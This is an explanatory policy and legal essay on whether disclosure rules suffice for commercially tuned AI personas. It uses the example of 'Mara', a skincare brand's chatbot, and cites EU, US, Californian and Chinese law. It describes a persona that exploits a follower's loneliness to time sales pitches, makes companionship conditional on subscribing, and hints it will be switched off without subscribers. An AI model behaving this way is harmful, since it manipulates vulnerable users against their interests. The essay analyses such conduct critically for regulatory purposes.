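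Age also counts as a vulnerability. The European Commission notes that children are particularly likely to become attached to AI systems, and gives the example of a system that fosters unhealthy attachment by simulating emotions. An older person with reduced cognitive capacity may also qualify. The ban therefore protects a lonely 14-year-old more clearly than a lonely 35-year-old woman, even if both receive the same message.

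### Why overselling usually falls short

The largest obstacle under either ban is the requirement of significant harm. The European Commission wants regulators to consider how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are.

A subscription at €30 a month costs €360 a year. A follower who did not want the serum has wasted that money, but for most people the loss is not a serious financial injury. EU consumers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days. If 10,000 followers subscribe for a year, they spend €3.6 million in total. Adding up their losses may not help the regulator, because the Commission considers scale relevant but still wants the effect on individuals to be material and significant in each case.

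Two of its examples involve companions. One uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may cause harm such as suicidal behaviour, so it could violate the ban. The other simulates emotion to be more appealing and keeps users engaged, but it is outside the ban because it is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency.

For Mara, then, the relationship is a greater legal risk than the sale. A regulator would have a much better case if the follower stops seeing her friends because Mara is always available, or keeps subscribing to products she cannot afford because she fears losing Mara. The European Commission recognises that psychological harm can build up over time, may not show at first and is difficult to measure.

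The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a cosmetics group with €2 billion in sales could be fined up to €140 million. The Commission wants regulators to interpret the prohibitions narrowly, partly because the fines are so large. Regulators are unlikely to use Article 5 against a brand just for promoting a serum too persistently.

### Aggressive selling under EU consumer law

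Consumer law has a lower threshold for harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits aggressive practices as well as hidden advertising, and the European Commission notes that the directive does not require significant harm.

Under Article 8 of the directive, a practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice, and is likely to lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to pressure someone, even without a threat. Regulators consider the practice's timing and persistence, and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

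Mara's brand has some power over the follower because it controls something she may have come to rely on. Making the evening messages conditional on a subscription puts pressure on her. Loneliness may not be a grave enough misfortune, although a recent bereavement probably would be. The brand might also argue that it did not know she was lonely because only the software had detected it. That defence would be weak, because the company built the software to respond to such signs and profits when it does.

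The directive gives extra protection to groups that are particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, if the trader could reasonably have foreseen the effect on them. A regulator then assesses the practice's effect on an average member of that group. In its 2021 guidance, the Commission treated those characteristics as examples and accepted that a regulator could assess a highly personalised practice from the perspective of the one person it targeted. Under that reading, it does not matter that most followers would have ignored Mara's offer.

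Some practices are unfair in all circumstances. A trader may not tell consumers that its job or livelihood is in danger unless they buy. An AI companion that says "They'll switch me off if nobody subscribes" comes close to this, though a court would have to decide whether software can have a job or livelihood. Traders also may not directly urge children to buy advertised products.

This directive gives EU regulators their best argument against the midnight offer. If they win, the follower should be entitled to a remedy such as compensation or an end to the contract. But regulators would first need a complaint from her or access to the chat records.

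### The planned Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission is preparing a Digital Fairness Act to update consumer law. The Commission's 2024 review of the existing rules estimated that unfair practices online cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. It held a public consultation from July to October 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the fourth quarter of 2026. The consultation covered manipulative interface designs, addictive features, influencer marketing, subscriptions and unfair personalisation, which together include nearly everything about Mara's offer.

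While the Act is only a proposal, it creates no obligations and gives regulators no new powers. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must first agree on a text, and companies usually get time to adapt after that. The Act could define exploitative personalisation more precisely than the current directive does, so regulators would not have to argue about "undue influence" in every case.

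### The American test for unfairness

Most American rules on synthetic personas concern deception, and Mara's offer may not be deceptive. But Section 5 of the FTC Act also prohibits unfair practices. To prove unfairness, the FTC must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

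Under its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC can count many small losses as one substantial injury. If 10,000 American followers pay $360 each, the FTC could point to $3.6 million, which is a clear advantage over the EU's Article 5. The brand would reply that its customers lost nothing because they got a working serum at the advertised price. Emotional harm is harder to use because the policy statement does not ordinarily treat it as sufficient by itself.

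The brand would also argue that the follower could have avoided any injury by refusing the offer. The FTC's best answer is that she did not know why the offer came at that moment. The 1980 statement lists undue influence over highly susceptible buyers among the practices that can prevent free decisions, but its example, fraudulent cures sold to cancer patients, is much more serious.

A clear personalisation disclosure would help the brand here, because a follower who knows that her loneliness prompted the offer can more easily resist it. The disclosure would not help a follower who depended on Mara too much to refuse. The brand could cite the comfort that followers get from the chats as a benefit, but the FTC could answer that Mara can comfort people without using their loneliness to time a sale.

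This argument is plausible but untested. A separate federal law on online subscriptions gives the FTC an easier case if the brand hides the terms, signs people up without their clear consent or makes it hard to cancel. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims about its Prime subscriptions under that law and Section 5. Mara's brand can comply with the subscription law and still use people's loneliness to choose whom to approach.

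### The FTC's inquiry into companions

On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about their companion chatbots. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, develop their characters, use what people write, and test for harm to children. The answers could show what the companies reward their models for during tuning.

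The FTC opened the inquiry under its power to study an industry, which does not require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. The inquiry focuses on children and teenagers, and none of the seven companies is a consumer brand that runs its own persona to sell products. The FTC does not appear to have published any findings yet. Its similar study of social media and video services began in December 2020 and led to a report in September 2024.

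### California's law for children

California went beyond disclosure, though only for minors, with SB 1119, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. Its sponsors named it Adam's Law after a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. They describe it in the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* as the country's most comprehensive protection for children who use chatbots.

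From 1 July 2027, an operator must assess the risks to minors before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026). Independent auditors will check whether operators comply, and the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. Public prosecutors and children who suffer actual harm can sue. The law also removes SB 243's separate duties towards users the operator knows are minors, including the reminders every three hours.

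The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) shows how closely the June version of the bill regulated tuning. Operators would have had to take measures to stop a chatbot from doing any of the following with a child:

- asking for gifts or other spending
- helping to advertise products during a chat
- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often
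- flattering the child excessively

Operators also could not have used data about a child to target advertisements. The bill defined flattery as validating users' preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of increasing engagement, and considered it excessive if it was likely to substantially impair their autonomy. A regulator could therefore have examined what the operator rewards as well as what the chatbot writes. Operators would have had to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. Deletion would have prevented a persona from later using what a child confided to sell something.

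The legislature amended the bill again before passing it. The final bill kept limits on targeted advertising and emotional manipulation, but some of the June details may have changed. An earlier version would have sent every audit report to the attorney general. Under the final law, the attorney general receives a report only on request and must have a reason for requesting it.

None of this would protect the 35-year-old follower. A child who received the same offer would be much better protected, and the brand would have to find out which of its followers are children.

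### Other states that restrict dependence

Washington's and Oregon's companion laws also restrict techniques that make minors dependent, including having a companion express distress or loneliness when a minor tries to leave. Several apps did this to adults in the study by De Freitas and colleagues. Washington's law also covers asking a minor to spend money that the chatbot presents as necessary to maintain the relationship. Mara's offer of evening messages for subscribers comes very close to this.

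These laws can apply whether or not the software reads a face or a voice. The Oregon Legislature's definition of a companion includes "algorithms that recognize emotion from input," and that input can be typed text. But an operator does not have to tell users that the software is reading their emotions merely because it counts as a companion under this definition.

Utah has the most direct American restriction on using conversations to choose advertisements, and it protects adults too. Since May 2025, companies that supply mental health chatbots there may not use what a person writes to choose which product to advertise or to customise how they present it. The law exempts advertisements for the chatbot itself. It applies only to chatbots that people could reasonably believe provide therapy, so a skincare persona that listens sympathetically is probably not covered unless the brand presents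 the chats as treatment.

### China's restrictions

China's reminder for users who show signs of excessive dependence protects adults as well as children, but Mara can still offer the follower a subscription a minute later.

The December 2025 draft went further. It would have barred providers from making it a design goal to replace people's social contacts, control their psychology or induce dependence, and from using emotional traps to lead people into unreasonable decisions. The second rule fits Mara's offer better than anything in the AI Act, because it mentions emotional manipulation and has no threshold of significant harm. The government changed other parts of the draft before issuing the final measures, so the draft is better evidence of what worried regulators than of what the law now requires.

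### Mara's offer in different circumstances

The brand's legal risk depends heavily on the details of the midnight offer. If Mara makes it once to an employed adult who can easily cancel, EU regulators could allege undue influence and the FTC could allege unfairness, but neither would have an easy case. If Mara repeats it every night and threatens to end the friendship, the EU case becomes much stronger. If software also detects the follower's sadness from her voice, the brand must tell her about the emotion recognition. If the follower is 15, the brand may violate the EU's ban on urging children to buy and, from January, Washington's restriction on selling a relationship to minors. A label saying that Mara is an AI character owned by the brand would not be a defence to any of these claims.

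## Is disclosure enough for a tuned persona?

Whether the law should require only disclosure for a tuned persona depends on how people react to the disclosure and on what makes manipulation wrong.

### The argument for disclosure

The case for relying on disclosure has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Adults may decide for themselves what to buy and how to spend their evenings.
2. A decision is their own if they know what they are dealing with when they make it.
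3. A disclosure gives them that knowledge, costs little and forbids nothing.
4. The law should therefore require disclosure and leave the rest to them.

ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, comes close to this position. Its *AI Companions Risk Over Regulation With State Legislation* (2025) describes clear disclosures, limits on reward systems that keep people online, and professional oversight of mental health chatbots as much more reasonable than North Carolina's proposed duty of loyalty.

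EASE's *Consequences of conflict of interest disclosure* (2012), a science editors' summary of a medical article, notes that disclosure involves minimal regulation and costs less than more thorough remedies. The brand behind Mara could add a one-sentence disclosure to the chat in an afternoon. Retraining Mara to stop responding to signs of loneliness would take much longer and might reduce sales. A disclosure rule also leaves the brand free to say what it likes, although compelling it to add a statement raises its own First Amendment question.

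Disclosure also lets people enjoy a persona they know is artificial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) suggests that playing on people's emotions in drama may not be wrong at all. A follower who knows that Mara is software and likes the chats anyway resembles someone who chooses to see a sad play. A rule that made Mara cold would take away what that follower enjoys.

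The phrase "what they are dealing with" is the weak point because it could mean a machine, a company's salesperson, or a system that has learned when this particular follower is most likely to say yes. The second premise is most convincing in the last sense, but most labels disclose only that the persona is a machine.

### The argument against

Critics of identity labels argue that people who chat with software usually know they are doing so, and that a label does not reveal a persona's purpose or what information it has about them. They add that people can become attached to a persona they know is artificial, as Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue about AI companions.

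The first two points are objections only to the wrong kind of disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that their identity label made no practical difference, and they want to add disclosure of intent to it. Attachment is a harder problem. A follower could read that Mara's sympathy is a sales technique, believe it, and still subscribe because she doesn't want to lose the evening messages.

Another objection applies to disclosures of every kind. Telling people about a conflict of interest can make the adviser behave worse.

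### When disclosure makes advice worse

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested the effects of disclosure with jars of coins. Participants called estimators guessed what a jar was worth and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers, who had better information, suggested a value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high. According to *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011), these advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose their incentive. Estimators did not discount the advice enough to compensate, so disclosure left them with less money and the advisers with more. A later experiment with house prices had very similar results.

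The researchers suggest that advisers inflate their advice because they expect people to discount it (strategic exaggeration) and because they feel freer to mislead someone they have warned (moral licensing). In a follow-up study, participants judged deliberately misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came first. But a smaller group of advisers toned down their advice, fearing that people who knew about the conflict would dismiss an obvious exaggeration.

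Disclosure could ease the consciences of the people who run Mara, although Mara itself has none. A marketing manager might find it easier to approve the midnight offer once a banner in every chat identifies Mara as the brand's AI character. This is an extrapolation from advisers in a laboratory to a marketing department, so it needs testing.

Strategic exaggeration is more worrying for a tuned persona because software can do the equivalent without a motive. If a disclosure reduces sales, a system that learns from sales will favour replies that win them back. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment could not detect this because their chatbot had no data on which disclosure each participant saw. The reduction they measured could therefore shrink once a real persona adapted to the disclosure.

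Disclosure can also put pressure on the person it is supposed to protect. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, advisers recommended one of two dice rolls, each with its own prizes. The better roll was worth more than twice as much on average, but some advisers got a prize of their own only if the other person chose the worse one. Among people these advisers told to choose the worse roll, 52% did so when the adviser kept quiet about the conflict and 81% when the adviser disclosed it. People who read the disclosure trusted the advice less, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about refusing.

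The effect was much weaker when the disclosure came secretly from an outside source. This suggests that in chats, the app should display the notice instead of having Mara say it. If Mara said "The company that runs me earns money if you subscribe", it could sound like a request for help. A follower who knows that Mara is software has less reason to worry about causing offence, though an attached follower might worry anyway.

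Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report mixed results from laboratory experiments, some of which suggest that feedback, sanctions and social norms can reduce the harmful effects. But they argue that the encouraging experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, suggest that disclosure rules may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Competition may protect Mara's followers less, because although they can easily compare serums, no rival persona has two months of their conversations.

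Loewenstein and colleagues still consider disclosure desirable because people deserve accurate information, but they worry that it will replace more effective measures, such as removing the conflict of interest.

### What a label would have to cure

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and their theories have different implications for labels. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as hidden influence on someone's decisions. This distinguishes it from persuasion, which openly offers people reasons, and coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative, because in both of those cases people know what is happening.

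Their example is someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. If friends parade fine martinis in front of this person and the person gives in, the friends have not manipulated anybody, because the temptation was in plain view. But if other friends know the person worries about weight, and quietly post articles about alcohol and weight gain where the person will see them, they have manipulated the person into not drinking, even though the decision was a good one.

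On this theory, full disclosure could fix what is wrong with the midnight offer. If the follower knows that Mara sympathised first because people who write messages like hers buy more after receiving sympathy, she can take that into account, and if she still subscribes, the choice is her own.

The disclosure would have to tell her a lot, though. In a companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser and colleagues write that telling people they are targets is not enough. They also need to know who is manipulating them, how and why. An identity label provides none of that information, and a commercial disclosure provides only the "who".

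The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues think not, because people can roughly guess why the pictures are there. An influence is hidden when it violates assumptions that people can normally rely on. A follower may reasonably assume that a persona offering sympathy at midnight is not leading up to a sales pitch, and a disclosure can correct that assumption in a sentence or two.

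Disclosure labels matter less under the theory of manipulation in Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the theory holds that beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. Manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of such standards. It need not be secret, since people can recognise a guilt trip and still feel guilty.

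Mara's offer could work the same way. The follower may feel grateful to Mara, or afraid of losing a friend, even though she knows Mara is software and will not miss her. A label corrects a false belief but may leave the misplaced emotion as strong as before. The warnings about flattery had weak effects, which is consistent with this worry.

Other philosophers describe some manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. The encyclopedia's list of everyday tactics includes threatening to withdraw one's friendship. Mara uses a milder version when she offers to check on the follower every evening only if the follower subscribes. Disclosure does not reduce that pressure, because the condition was never hidden.

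Susser and colleagues would reply that open pressure is not manipulation. If the follower cannot resist it, the brand has coerced her, and if she can but doesn't, she has acted on a bad reason. That may be the right definition, but it does not show that the law should allow the offer.

Neither theory easily covers a system that learned its tactics from sales data without anyone planning them. Susser and colleagues require that someone meant the influence to be hidden, and Noggle's definition requires an attempt. Michael Klenk's theory, which the encyclopedia also covers, fits this case better. In his view, people manipulate when they influence others without caring whether their method reveals good reasons to act. A company that rewards Mara for sales and never checks how Mara gets them would be manipulating customers by that definition.

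### Personalisation worth keeping

A follower with a fragrance allergy wants Mara to remember it, and one with $15 to spend would rather hear about the small bottle. Mara might also persuade someone to start wearing sunscreen after years of putting it off. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recognise that their findings create a trade-off. Chatbots could help governments and other institutions inform people, but disclosing the intent behind them could reduce goodwill towards those institutions. A stern notice might also make good advice less persuasive.

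Shlomo Cohen, another philosopher in the encyclopedia's survey, argues that manipulation is not even typically bad. Many of the things he counts as manipulation make social life easier, such as using non-rational influences to calm someone's insecurities. On this view, Mara's sympathy is not wrong in itself.

Susser and colleagues are more sceptical. They point out that companies routinely cite personalisation to justify collecting data. They also think manipulation does some harm even when it leads people towards their own goals, because it interferes with how people make decisions.

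One way to separate helpful tailoring from the midnight offer is to ask what would happen if the persona gave its reason. "I chose this one because you're allergic to fragrance" makes a recommendation more convincing, while "I chose tonight because you said you had nobody to talk to" would probably ruin it. The philosopher Luc Bovens, whom Susser and colleagues quote, wrote that nudges "typically work better in the dark." The test is imperfect, because even harmless encouragement to wear sunscreen might lose some force when explained. Still, sellers who tailor their advice to people's needs probably have the least to fear from explaining it.

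### Four remedies applied to one offer

The table shows how four stronger remedies would change Mara's midnight offer.

| Remedy | What would change | What someone would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Intent disclosure | A notice beside the offer explains that the brand trained Mara to sell subscriptions | Mara's instructions and what the training rewarded |
| Personalisation disclosure | The notice explains why she got this offer tonight | Which facts or inferences affected the message |
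| Duty of loyalty | The brand may not use her trust against her interests | Whether the offer served her or exploited her |
| Ban on a particular use | Mara may not use signs of loneliness to sell | Whether lonely followers get different offers |

### Intent disclosure: verification and habit

An intent disclosure is only as reliable as the company that writes it, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and auditable. For a tuned persona, an auditor would need to check more than the written instructions. Mara's full instructions might be "Be warm and remember what customers tell you," and the brand could publish them truthfully even if it had trained the model on conversations that ended in a sale. A useful disclosure would have to mention that training, and the auditor would need the training records to confirm it.

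The notice may also lose its effect if a follower sees it every evening. Showing it only beside an offer would help. Someone who chats on 60 evenings and gets five offers would then see it five times instead of 60.

A disclosure could change what a brand does even if few followers read it. Loewenstein and colleagues cite research on health and safety disclosures which found that any benefits came more often from changes by companies than by the public. For example, a brand might drop a sales goal it would not want a journalist to quote.

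### Personalisation disclosure: too short or too long

A short notice about personal data leaves out relevant information, and a complete one overwhelms the reader. Susser and colleagues call this the transparency paradox. The model behind Ash, the mental health chatbot, makes 39 predictions. A notice that spent ten words on each would run to 390 words, far more than the message itself. A single sentence is readable but may omit the cue that mattered most, and the operator may not know which cue that was.

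It might be easier to tell people how their treatment differs from other people's. A notice such as "Customers who write during the day rarely get this offer" is short, and an auditor could check it against the brand's records. The app could also show what Mara would have written to a stranger.

That comparison would reveal the tailoring but would not provide independent advice, because Mara's reply to a stranger would also come from the seller. Loewenstein and colleagues found that people gave less weight to a biased adviser when they also heard from an unbiased one. This seemed to work only if the disclosures identified which adviser was which, the bias was obvious and both pieces of advice arrived together.

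### A duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty would regulate how a company uses people's trust, regardless of what it discloses. Doctors and lawyers already owe such duties to people who depend on them. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015), the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed extending the idea to online businesses as "information fiduciaries" to protect privacy and prevent overreaching. *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (Balkin, 2020) bases the duty on people's dependence on companies that use their data to predict and control what they do.

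Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have developed a related proposal. The Regulatory Review's *With Great Power Comes Great Loyalty* summarises their observation that people confide in online services because they relate to them more like intimate friends than like businesses. This is even truer of a persona that asks about users' personal lives. *Legislating Data Loyalty* (Hartzog and Richards, 2022) combines a general duty with specific ones for situations that invite self-dealing, including personalisation and persuasion.

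It is unclear what loyalty would require of a seller. Richards and Hartzog's *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) itself raises the question of whether loyalty means obedience or acting in people's best interests. If it means best interests, Mara might have to tell the follower that a pharmacy's $8 cream would work just as well, something shops do not normally have to tell customers. A narrower duty would let the brand sell its serum but not use what the follower confided against her. For example, the brand could use her allergy to choose a product for her, but it could not time its pitch for when she feels lonely.

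Hartzog and Richards (2022), in *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty*, acknowledge that critics call duties of loyalty unworkable and vague, but argue that loyalty can be both flexible and clear. Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, worry instead that the idea will make lawmakers complacent about the power of large platforms and lead them to give up on stronger regulation. A privacy scholar writing on TeachPrivacy replies that Khan and Pozen took the proposal too literally, since his own version borrows concepts from fiduciary law without applying that law directly. Platform power is less of an issue for a skincare brand, where the bigger difficulty is that managers are supposed to earn money for the owners, and the most profitable offer may be disloyal to customers.

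North Carolina has come closest to writing this duty into a chatbot law. UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 624 (2025-2026)* describes a bill that would ban designing chatbots in ways that significantly conflict with users' best interests and would add separate duties on influence and emotional dependence. North Carolina General Assembly's *Amendment House Bill 301* (2026) proposed a duty of loyalty together with disclosure rules for AI advertising and paid influencers. But in August, Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed no North Carolina bill among the chatbot bills that had passed at least one chamber.

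### Bans on particular uses

Lawmakers could instead prohibit specific practices. Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model bill from a children's advocacy group, would set design requirements for features likely to cause compulsive use or emotional dependence in minors. A similar rule for adults might prohibit using signs of a user's loneliness to time or word an offer.

The first difficulty is definition. Broad definitions cover too much, and IAPP's *A View from DC* warns that Washington's companion law will apply to ordinary company chatbots as they become more conversational. A general ban on "manipulation" would be even harder to apply, since philosophers have not agreed on what the term means. Sunstein still proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation, and argues that an approximate definition is enough if it identifies the forms governments should regulate.

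Enforcing a narrow ban also requires a way to detect violations that leave no trace in the brand's records. Suppose a regulator opened 1,000 test accounts that described the same skin problems and budgets and wrote at the same hours, but had only half of them mention being alone. If 40% of that half received the subscription offer, compared with 15% of the other half, the regulator would have strong evidence that the system was using loneliness to target the offer. The regulator would not need to understand the model, but would have to keep the brand from recognising the accounts.

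The other objection is paternalism. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) argues that manipulation and paternalistic coercion are wrong for similar reasons, because both fail to respect people's autonomy and replace their choices with those of outsiders who know less about their lives. A ban on using loneliness to sell is much less open to that criticism than a ban on adult companions would be, because the follower could still chat with Mara and buy the serum. A person who would have welcomed the offer would lose something, but she could ask for a subscription herself.

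A waiting period would interfere even less. In follow-ups to the dice experiment, people were less likely to take bad advice if they had time to think or could decide in private. Mara could still mention the subscription at midnight, but the follower would have to sign up the next day, on a page where Mara does not appear.
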